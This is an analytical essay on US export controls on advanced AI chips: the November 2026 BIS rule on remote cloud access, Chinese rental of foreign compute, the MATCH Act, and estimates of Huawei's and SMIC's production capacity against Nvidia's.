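American export law covers the movement of goods, software and technology, and BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity moved none of these. Under that guidance, quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". A Chinese company that couldn't lawfully buy a B300 therefore appeared able to rent one.

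Later measures came closer to covering renting, but none clearly did. The 2023 licence requirement applied to chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China, but didn't specify whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" the Chinese company that rented it. In May 2025 BIS issued a policy statement about cloud providers that train AI models for Chinese companies. Supplying such a provider became a red flag, a warning sign of possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A foreign company that did the training could end up on the Entity List if the model could support such uses. The January 2026 licensing rule for sales to China went further for the chips it covered, since BIS required buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users. BIS introduced a general licence requirement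 for renting only in November 2026.

### How much Chinese companies rent

Chips that Chinese users rent abroad are hard to count because they appear neither in figures for chips located in China nor in figures for chips owned by Chinese entities. Only the rental contract connects them to a Chinese user.

ChinaTalk estimated that chips rented abroad came to about a fifth of China's domestic supply in November 2026. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that they would make up a quarter of China's total by the end of 2026. If that total includes the rented chips, the forecast implies considerably more renting than ChinaTalk's estimate, because a fifth of the domestic supply is only about a sixth of the total. Either way, renting is probably smaller than smuggling, which may account for about a third of China's compute, but renting has required no false paperwork.

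The business is also several years old. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion from January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel described ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle, Google and other clouds. He said Malaysia had been adding around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. These were spoken remarks about all kinds of computing, not only AI chips, but they fit the trade figures. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips as American controls on China tightened, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a legal commentary on the new rule.

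### What the November 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the sender knows that the data centre gives restricted companies access to computing power above 12 million TPP (total processing performance). A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. The bureau reviews licence applications case by case.

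BIS regulates how a rented chip is used, but still does not say that renting it out is an export. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips for Thai customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within Thailand, even if the chips never leave their racks. That transfer needs a licence like any other. Whoever possesses the chips must get the licence, even an operator that had no part in importing them. WilmerHale finds no exception for foreign data centres run by American companies.

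The rule does not cover data centres in the United States. Its wording is slightly confusing, because the summary refers to "overseas data centers" while the explanation that follows says "wherever located". But the licence requirement applies only to exports, re-exports and in-country transfers, and American regulations define in-country transfers as taking place within a foreign country, as National Law Review points out. A Chinese company can therefore rent 10,000 GPUs in Virginia without triggering the requirement, but a provider would need a licence to rent it 1,000 in Johor. American officials could inspect the Virginia site much more easily, but the rule does not require a licence application that they could refuse.

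The rule adds up a customer's access across data centres connected by physical or digital networks that let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A provider therefore can't avoid the threshold by spreading one customer over several of its own linked buildings.

It is less clear whether a provider must add up separate customers' use. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s from one data centre. Together they use about 15.8 million TPP, which is over the threshold, but each uses only a tenth of that. WilmerHale describes the count as covering access by restricted companies, which suggests adding them together. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as covering access by a single restricted company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud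 Computing* (2026) concludes that the rule does not clearly settle the question. The answer could determine whether a large cloud company with many small Chinese customers needs a licence.

**Customer checks.** A company selling chips or servers to a data centre must get enough information to show BIS how the data centre screens its own customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the law presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Sellers therefore have a strong reason to ask.

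Data centres may also have to ask their customers who their clients are. If a Singaporean start-up rents chips in Thailand to train a model for a Chinese carmaker, its work counts as providing compute for the carmaker. Supplying a finished model to a Chinese company also counts as providing compute for that company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects providers will need to rewrite contracts to get this information about clients. When a sale needs no licence, the seller must still tell the buyer that a later change of use could require one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

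**Existing providers.** A data centre that was already supplying a "significant volume" of compute to restricted companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if it wants to continue. It must hold the licence by then, so applying in time is not enough. That could be difficult, since Senator Warren had already complained of delays at BIS. The rule does not define "significant volume" here, although lawyers assume it means the same 12 million TPP.

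The stated penalty for missing the deadline is that the data centre may "face future export restrictions". This is weaker than a direct ban, and WilmerHale could not identify which prohibition such a licence would lift. This may be because continuing an existing rental involves no change of use, so BIS could not call it a transfer.

**Recommender systems.** Providers don't need a licence for computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products, services or content, but they must report the arrangement to BIS. The exception excludes any system that generates new content. It matters to companies such as ByteDance, whose main product depends on recommending videos.

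The same chip can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night, so someone has to check how it is being used. A provider could look for signs of training in power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested that method on customers who disguise their work. Without it, the provider has to rely on what the customer says. This provision requires more knowledge of how a chip is used than any other in the rule, and it is the one BIS is least able to check from outside.

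The rule separately requires a licence for advanced chips sent to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. The Commerce Department can add other countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. The other law firms' summaries list only the first five countries, possibly because older controls already covered most of the Middle East.

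American-owned recipients in the five countries are exempt if their suppliers report each month. The reports must list the parties and their parent companies, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date (National Law Review, 2026). Together with licence applications from everyone else, they should give BIS a fairly complete record of legal shipments of advanced chips to these countries. Before November, BIS had no comparable record for most buyers there. The exemption does not cover renting. If Microsoft bought chips for a site in Malaysia, the purchase could be exempt, but renting more than 12 million TPP of them to a Chinese company would still need a licence.

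### What the threshold allows

The US Bureau of Industry and Security set the threshold in total processing performance (TPP), so the number of chips it allows depends on the chip model. The National Law Review calculated how many chips of each model would exceed it.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
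| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

In May 2025 BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. Ten megawatts can power about 8,000 H100s, not counting cooling, based on the power needs of the 20,000-chip cluster that Sastry and colleagues describe. A group of 758 H100s needs just under one megawatt, which would hardly stand out in a satellite image or an electricity bill. A government can find a group this small only through the provider's records.

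To see what 758 H100s could do, assume again that each sustains 40% of a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Together they perform

758 × 0.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> ≈ 3.0 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second.

Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is about 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. At that speed, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level at which President Biden's order required reports, would take more than ten years. So a customer just below the threshold can't train a frontier model in any useful time, which suggests BIS left a comfortable margin.

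The margin is much smaller for running models. If a capable model fits on one server with eight GPUs, a customer with 757 H100s could run 94 copies of it continuously without the provider needing a licence. TPP also measures the chips' speed, regardless of how long they are rented. A company that rents 700 H100s for five years stays below the threshold, while one that rents 800 for a week exceeds it, even though the first does more than 200 times as much computing.

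### A customer with ten providers

The Chinese customer could also rent 757 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers in different countries without any provider crossing the threshold. Together, the 7,570 chips could perform about 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 90 days. With 42 providers, the customer could reach 10<sup>26</sup> in the same period.

Using all those chips for one training run would be difficult, because the sites would have to exchange data over the internet. Developers have trained models across continents this way, but those models were much smaller than frontier models. Such a run might also make the sites "linked data centres", since BIS includes digital links. The providers could reply that their customer had connected its own programs and that their facilities were not operating as a unified whole. The customer could avoid the question by giving each site a separate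 job, such as running a model, testing it or generating training data.

Each provider would know about its own 757 chips but have no reason to know about the others. The companies that sold the chips would know slightly more, because they have to collect information about each data centre's customer checks. If one company had supplied all ten providers, the same Chinese name might appear in ten of its files. But providers often buy through different server makers and resellers, and under the rule sellers must understand how a data centre screens its customers but don't have to track how much each customer rents elsewhere.

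BIS could compile such a total by demanding the records of all ten providers or their suppliers, but it would first need a reason to ask, and none of these rentals would prompt a licence application that might give it one. The monthly reports from the five countries would help only a little, because they cover only shipments to American-owned companies. They must also name any additional end users of the chips, but that might or might not include a data centre's tenants. Each host government would see only the one building in its own country.

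The customer knows about all ten contracts, and the Chinese government could ask it about them. Beijing may therefore be better able than Washington to find out how much American-designed computing power Chinese companies rent abroad, although it has no control over the data centres.

Splitting orders would be much harder for the whole Chinese industry than for one customer. Epoch AI estimates that chips inside China, including smuggled ones, amounted to roughly 1.9 million H100e at the end of 2025. To rent a fifth of that, about 380,000 H100e, without any provider needing a licence, Chinese companies would need slightly more than 500 separate rentals, each just below the threshold, and more if providers have to add their Chinese customers together. They would have to use many small clouds, which would cost more and have slower connections than a single large site. The rule can therefore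 probably reduce large-scale renting even if it misses a determined customer who keeps each contract small, but it will be much less useful for estimating how much renting remains.

### Whether BIS has the authority

Congress had been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given BIS explicit power over remote access to controlled chips through cloud services. BIS had supported the bill, but Congress had not passed it when BIS issued the rule, so the agency relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

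WilmerHale sees two problems with relying on the 2018 act. BIS had previously advised that its regulations didn't cover providing computing capacity, and its support for the bill implied that it needed a new law. BIS could reply that agencies often welcome a clearer statute for powers they already have, and that export law has long restricted goods according to how a buyer will use them. That argument is strongest when BIS attaches conditions to a new shipment. It is weaker when BIS tells a foreign operator that renting out chips it already has is now a "transfer", since the operator hasn't sent anything to anyone.

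BIS also claims that some renting was illegal all along. It reads the 2023 requirement as applying whenever a restricted company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, which BIS defines as using more than half of its compute. Companies that broke this requirement "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure". Morrison Foerster calls the assertions about earlier deployments "significant but contestable", and the commentary in National Law Review is sarcastic about a prohibition that few companies in Southeast Asia had noticed. Those companies had some reason to think the renting was legal, because BIS announced in 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, including restrictions on AI models that would have limited cloud services to China. A court might well ask why BIS had never clearly said that the prohibition was already in force.

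The legal doubt may have less effect on foreign providers than these weaknesses suggest. A cloud company in Singapore could win the legal argument and still be refused chips by Nvidia, because misjudging the law would be too great a risk for Nvidia. A provider that expects to need new chips every year or two therefore has good reason to comply with a rule that a court might later reject. The exception is a company that already has all the chips it wants and does no business in the United States, which can wait until the law is settled.

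### Objections from industry

Lawyers for the industry mostly object to the work involved. A cloud company has to measure TPP across its whole customer base, although customers constantly add and drop capacity. It must also trace who owns those customers, and sometimes who their clients are. WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low", since the AI Diffusion Rule would have let each buyer acquire more than twice as much in a year without a licence. The comparison is imperfect, because that allowance was for buying chips and this threshold is for serving restricted companies. A provider with no such customers can operate at any size, but it still has to prove that it has none.

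Katten warns that the rule also affects those who finance data centres. A lender may have approved a loan because the operator had a long contract with a Chinese tenant, and that contract may now depend on a licence. Because the rule contains no lasting exemption for contracts signed before November, the operator could lose the income from the contract and still owe the loan.

The government replies that the old position made little sense, because a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced chips anywhere in the world could still get the same computing power over a network. BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls" and lists the dangers of leaving the gap open, including weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The rule makes an exception for recommender systems and sets no limit on non-restricted customers, which is meant to spare ordinary business. The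 government's argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks renting should be unrestricted while buying is banned, but it doesn't address the complaints about unclear definitions. BIS could still fix those, since it is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may not have wanted the rule in this form. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale take this unusual wording as a sign that the administration was divided over issuing the rule. BIS must still process the licences and enforce the rule.

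### The countries where the chips are

China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rule, but China cannot directly stop it because the chips and data centres are outside China. The governments of Malaysia, Singapore and other host countries matter more in practice because they can enter the data centres, demand records under their own laws and withhold electricity from operators that don't give satisfactory answers. They also stand to lose from the rule, since Chinese demand helped pay for many of the buildings.

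Shortly before the rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. Comparing the two figures would help officials detect smuggling. A site that had imported 10,000 H100s should draw at least 12 megawatts when they are busy. If it never drew more than six, Malaysian officials could ask whether half the chips were idle, stored somewhere or gone. This comparison was difficult to make in the Megaspeed case, where import records and site visits came from different sources.

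The disclosures would reveal much less about renting. A chip uses about the same electricity whether its customer is in Penang or Shenzhen, so Malaysia would also have to require data centres to name their tenants. Some tenant records may be in Singapore, where companies that run data centres in Malaysia often have their headquarters. Malaysian officials could demand the records from the local subsidiary, but they would need Singapore's help to get any contracts kept by the parent company.

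Washington has given host governments reasons to cooperate. When BIS reviews licence applications for the five countries, it will consider how effective each country's export controls are and how well its government works with American enforcement officers. The Commerce Department also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond by restricting their exports to the United States or tightening controls on chips. Malaysia's disclosure requirement could therefore help Malaysian companies get chips, if the government shares what it learns. Singapore faces the same choice about whether to share its cloud companies' customer records. Sharing them would help Washington see who rents the chips, but it could also drive away Chinese customers who came to Southeast Asia because nobody there asked who they were.

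## Limiting what rival factories can make

A Chinese company that could buy enough good chips from Huawei would have little reason to smuggle Nvidia chips or rent them in Malaysia. Controls on finished chips therefore work only while Chinese factories produce less than Chinese AI companies need. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan have tried to keep output low by withholding chipmaking machines, and the United States has added controls on memory and on foreign foundries.

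### What the factory needs

A chip's computing power depends heavily on how many transistors a factory can print on each square millimetre of silicon. EUV machines print with light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, while older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nanometres. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, put water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. A factory without EUV can still print fine lines by splitting a dense pattern into several sparser ones and exposing the wafer once for each. Every extra exposure takes machine time and must line up almost perfectly with the one before, so the factory makes fewer wafers and ruins more of the chips on each one.

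SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes Ascend processors for Huawei this way. Industry insiders think only about 40% of these chips work, compared with the usual 80%, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. If so, SMIC needs twice as many wafers to make the same number of good chips. Its transistors are only half as dense as those in Nvidia's new Rubin chips, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI expects no Chinese EUV machines until after 2030, and thinks SMIC can't get past the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process until then.

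Defects also limit the size of a chip, because one flaw can ruin the whole die. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of the dies for a 137-square-millimetre phone processor work. With the same density of defects, only 12% would work at 800 square millimetres, about the largest size a factory can print. Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and TSMC made many of the dies used in these chips. The Ascend 950 of 2026 relies much more on SMIC and has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. The smaller dies probably explain why, by Huawei's published figures, the newer chip has less processing power than the older one.

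High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is in even shorter supply. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was producing very little of it at the start of 2026, so Huawei designed two versions of the 950. The 950PR probably uses slower memory that CXMT can make in quantity. Huawei intends it for reading a user's prompt, which requires a lot of arithmetic for each piece of data fetched. The 950DT has faster memory for writing the answer, which requires the chip to fetch the model's weights repeatedly.

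Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory, is China's strongest point. Companies such as JCET and Tongfu have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades, and they can still import many of the machines they need.

### Who licenses each input

| Input | Main foreign suppliers | Who restricts sales to China | What China has anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | The Netherlands, since 2019 | None |
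| DUV machines | ASML, Nikon | The Netherlands and Japan, for the better models | At least 340 machines |
| Etching, deposition and inspection tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA; Tokyo Electron | The United States and Japan | Older purchases, and a growing local industry |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | The United States, since December 2024 | A dwindling stockpile, smuggled memory and CXMT's output |
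| Foundry services | TSMC | The United States; Taiwan is considering tougher rules | SMIC, and dies bought from TSMC through a front company |
| Bonding machines for stacking chips | Besi, EV Group | Mostly nobody | Rising imports |

Washington's first effort to limit rival chip factories was its most successful. In 2018 it began urging the Dutch to restrict EUV sales to SMIC, which would otherwise have received its first machine in 2019, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*. The Dutch extended their controls to the best DUV machines in 2023.

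The United States can control sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), most of which is Korean, because its foreign direct product rule covers goods made abroad with American technology. But a delay before the control took effect let Chinese companies stockpile the memory. Samsung shipped about 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, Epoch AI estimates, and Chinese companies had built up about 13 million by the time the control took effect in January 2025. Epoch AI thinks the stockpile was enough for one to two million Ascend chips, more than Huawei made in all of 2025.

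The remaining differences between the allies' rules mostly concern machines already in China. Lithography machines need regular maintenance, spare parts and software updates. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that American toolmakers are not allowed to service equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, but ASML and Tokyo Electron are, even where their governments would no longer let them sell the same machine. BIS has not substantively updated its own equipment controls since December 2024.

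Another difficulty is that many controls apply to particular factories. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) explains that a company can order a machine for an older plant and later move it to an advanced one. The sale is legal when the exporter makes it, so a government would have to keep inspecting factories in China to catch the move.

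Chinese companies have bought chipmaking equipment heavily while they could. They accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024, and China's stock of DUV machines has more than doubled since the end of 2023, according to Hindustan Times. A ban on new sales would not remove these machines, which is why the argument over servicing matters so much.

### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, which members of Congress introduced in April 2026, would press the Netherlands and Japan to adopt American rules. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the bill would ban sales of DUV immersion machines to anyone in China. It would also apply strict licensing to all plants and affiliates of five named Chinese companies (SMIC, CXMT, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory maker YMTC), so they could no longer avoid restrictions by moving machines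 between factories. An amendment removed a countrywide ban on certain etching machines.

The bill would give allies 150 days after enactment to introduce comparable controls, with a possible extension of up to 90 days, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). If the bill became law at the end of December, they would have until late May 2027, or late August with the full extension. After that, Washington would impose the controls itself under the foreign direct product rule. The delay allows time for diplomacy, but it also lets Chinese factories order more machines first, as they did with memory in 2024.

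By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to include the bill in the annual defence bill along with the Chip Security Act, Eastland reported, but Congress had yet to vote on the package. The negotiators had also softened the provision on servicing. Earlier versions would have stopped ASML from maintaining restricted machines in China, but the new version would allow it with American permission. This makes the bill easier for the Dutch to accept, but much of its effect would depend on whoever grants the permissions. Otherwise the bill would take discretion away from the executive branch, and future presidents could not drop the core controls without Congress.

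The Dutch government strongly objects to the MATCH Act. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). China provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, plans to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami.

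Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, also opposes the bill. According to the Romanian news report *O lege americană privind exporturile către China provoacă tensiuni cu UE* (Mediafax), he said that allies must agree on controls rather than impose them on each other, and that European controls have no leaks. But ASML's maintenance work in China is legal, so the servicing gap would exist even without leaks. European ministers have discussed a joint response in case the bill passes, but haven't said what it would be.

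The Dutch and US governments agree on the EUV ban but disagree about how much further to go. The ban has lasted seven years with Dutch consent. The MATCH Act would test whether the US can maintain a wider ban without that consent, when the company that must comply is Dutch and its own government is telling it that the Americans have gone too far.

### How much Huawei produces

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million. The gap in computing power is wider because Nvidia's chips are much more powerful. Huawei's output comes to about 880,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei's total is just under 4% of Nvidia's. Within Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, it is at most 6%.

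Most of those 1.5 million chips do not use Chinese HBM:

| Chip | Estimated units, 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would be about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028. Yet it also expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. These forecasts look contradictory, since Huawei's output seems to fall from 4% to 1% of Nvidia's as its memory problem eases.

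The 4% and 1% shares differ partly because only the 4% figure includes chips with foreign or slower memory. If one counts only chips with Chinese HBM in both years, Huawei's share rises from about 0.5% to 1%.

It rises so little because Nvidia is also getting more computing out of each gigabyte of memory. Nvidia's total advantage is its advantage in memory multiplied by its advantage in computing power per gigabyte:

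| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Nvidia's advantage in total compute | About 200 times | About 100 times |

The memory gap shrinks by a factor of nearly seven, but more than half of that gain disappears because Huawei's processors fall further behind. Huawei would make almost 1 million H100e in 2028 with Chinese HBM, slightly more than it makes from all sources in 2026, while Nvidia's output would roughly quadruple.

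The figure of 9 times is the least certain in the calculation because it depends on how much memory Nvidia puts in its Rubin Ultra chip. Reported plans range from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte, and Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes. On that assumption, some of Nvidia's apparent progress would come from using less memory per chip during a shortage. Huawei could do the same, but it would then need more processors from SMIC, whose production is also limited.

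Huawei also compares better with Nvidia when measured by how fast its chips can move data, which matters a great deal for running models. By that measure, Huawei's output with Chinese HBM rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. The conclusion still holds, but a government that cares mainly about how many AI agents China can run should expect a smaller American lead than the one in total computing power.

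McGuire, who defends the controls, reached a similar result in December 2025. On his most generous assumptions, Huawei would produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The agreement is reassuring, but both analyses rely on Huawei's published plans and on estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI's figures cover only Huawei. Epoch assumes Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power China produces, so the national total would be about a quarter higher.

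### DeepSeek's order

The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, TechNode reported, citing people familiar with the matter. This would be one of the largest known groups of Huawei chips. It would take half of the roughly 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and other Chinese companies want them too, so DeepSeek's schedule depends on how fast Huawei can produce them.

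Each 950DT has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100, so the order comes to roughly 80,000 H100e, less than 2% of what Google held at the end of 2025. DeepSeek intends to use the chips only to run models. According to Epoch AI, it tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia's when it couldn't complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers on site. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training where they can get them.

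The order is good evidence that a leading Chinese developer finds Huawei's chips useful. It is weaker evidence that the controls are failing, because one customer of this size would use up much of the supply.

### What Washington can see of Chinese production

The US government has been much better at limiting Chinese chip production than at measuring it. According to McGuire, the Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. McGuire treated 800,000, twice the highest public estimate, as a very aggressive assumption. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei alone made 800,000.

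The Commerce Department may have meant only chips whose processors came from Chinese factories, which would explain some of the difference. Many of Huawei's 2025 chips contained dies it had obtained from TSMC through Sophgo, which Epoch AI calls a shell company. Outsiders who took a 910C apart found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

Smuggled memory is even harder to count. Epoch AI estimates it from the monthly revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory that allegedly supply China. It treats any unusual increase as smuggling and converts the money into gigabytes at an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. Epoch calls the result highly speculative. American officials may have better sources, but nobody outside government can check them, and the public forecast of 200,000 gives little reason for confidence.

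Production will probably become harder to measure as the controls succeed, because the accounts of Taiwanese and Korean companies contain no record of a Huawei chip made without their parts.

### Huawei's plans

Huawei has published plans to double the performance of its Ascend chips with each generation through the 970 in 2028. SMIC's next process will increase transistor density by only about 20%, so most of the improvement has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, both of which make failures more expensive.

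Huawei also links more chips together. Nvidia's standard system connects 72 GPUs, and Huawei says it will ship one with 8,192 Ascends in late 2026. Every chip in Nvidia's system can exchange data with every other at full speed, but in Huawei's, data moving between distant chips passes through shared links that may be congested. Huawei doesn't publish the figures needed to judge how much this matters. Good software could keep most of the traffic between neighbouring chips, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best on large systems.

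Huawei wants to stack one layer of processor circuits on top of another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Two layers hold up to twice as many transistors in the same area without finer printing, which offers a way around the ban on EUV machines. Huawei has started with phone chips and plans to introduce the technique in the Ascend line in 2030. If a defect in either layer ruins the stack, a process that yields 12% good dies would yield fewer than 2% good stacks, before counting failures in joining the layers. Nvidia is expected to stack its own, much denser circuits from 2028.

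Existing export controls do little to restrict LogicFolding. They cover some of the tools that cut and fill the tiny vertical connections taller stacks require, but not most of the machines that join the layers. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of the joining machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. A government that wanted to restrict LogicFolding would therefore have to act soon, and it would again need European suppliers to cooperate.

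The other uncertainty is how many working memory chips CXMT can make. The analysts whose figures Epoch AI uses expect it to start 100,000 wafers for HBM each month in 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. But CXMT has begun making HBM3, which Korean companies first shipped in 2022, and only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

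Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030 if everything went well for China's memory makers. That would be only 12–18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028, so the United States would keep its lead, but it would also be more than half of what Nvidia makes in 2026. Tool and memory controls may therefore keep China well behind for years without keeping its computing power below any fixed level. That may be enough for a supporter of American dominance, but it would not be enough for Barnett's proposed cap on training, because a secret training run requires a certain number of chips regardless of how many Nvidia has made.

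### Whether controls speed up substitution

Critics argue that controls give China the customers and the motive to replace foreign machines. The Dutch parliament warned Congress that the MATCH Act could undermine the technological lead it is meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Hindustan Times makes the fullest case. The broker Bernstein estimates that Chinese toolmakers had less than 10% of their home market in 2021 and have more than 25% in 2026. Chinese customers who can't buy from ASML buy from Chinese toolmakers instead, and their orders pay for research that improves the next Chinese machines. ASML and its peers lose that money from their own research budgets.

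A ban on servicing could also backfire. One lithography expert, writing under a pseudonym, expects that a Chinese company, Shanghai Aishengna, would take over maintaining ASML's machines, and could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to study them. This may be one reason to prefer licences to a ban, since licences would keep ASML's engineers involved.

The harm would extend well beyond AI. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and it could not expand that production without new DUV machines. Memory prices are already high, and buyers are counting on new Chinese supply.

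Supporters can reasonably reply that substitution takes years. The best public estimates put Chinese EUV machines after 2030. Even for DUV immersion, Tom's Hardware found no confirmed production use of the machine made by SMEE, China's main lithography company. Bernstein's figure covers tools of every kind, so it may mostly reflect progress with machines that are easier to copy than lithography machines. If the next few years matter most for AI, the benefit of slowing China now could outweigh the harm of helping its toolmakers later.

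China's effort to replace foreign suppliers may also not depend much on American policy. Beijing set goals for making its own chips in 2015, before the current controls, and has discouraged imports of the Nvidia chips that Washington now allows. Looser controls would probably not persuade Beijing to give up on Huawei, but they might persuade individual Chinese factories to keep buying from ASML, which is what the critics want.

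The software argument is harder to answer. Developers who have to use Ascend chips find software faults that Huawei can then fix, and Nvidia built much of its advantage this way. Epoch AI sees this process starting in China, though it thinks Huawei's software is still years behind Nvidia's. Withholding chipmaking machines can't stop this process, and a shortage of Nvidia chips encourages it.

On present evidence, the EUV and HBM controls look well justified despite their drawbacks for a government that wants to slow Chinese AI, because China has no good replacement for EUV machines or HBM. The case for banning nearly all DUV sales is weaker. China already has hundreds of the machines, and the ban would hurt many industries unrelated to AI and reduce the Dutch goodwill that the EUV ban depends on. Narrower controls on spare parts and servicing at SMIC's advanced plants would have much of the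 same effect.

### American dependence on Taiwan

The United States also relies on factories it doesn't control. No manufacturer outside Taiwan is large enough for Nvidia, AMD or Apple, according to The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said in January 2026 that a blockade of the island or the destruction of its chip plants would be "an economic apocalypse".

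The US government has used subsidies and tariff threats to bring chip production back to the United States. Jacobs's *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* reports that TSMC has committed more than $50 billion to three plants in Arizona, and has agreed to add four more by 2028 and buy land for at least five others. Samsung is building in Texas, and Intel is expanding in Arizona and plans a large site in Ohio. Together the projects should increase American chip capacity by about half by 2030, but the country would still make around 10% of the world's chips.

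The Arizona plants also don't produce finished chips. As of April 2026, chips made in the United States still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, The Straits Times reported. If a blockade of Taiwan began before the United States had enough packaging capacity of its own, a processor made in Phoenix would be as unusable as one stuck in Taiwan.

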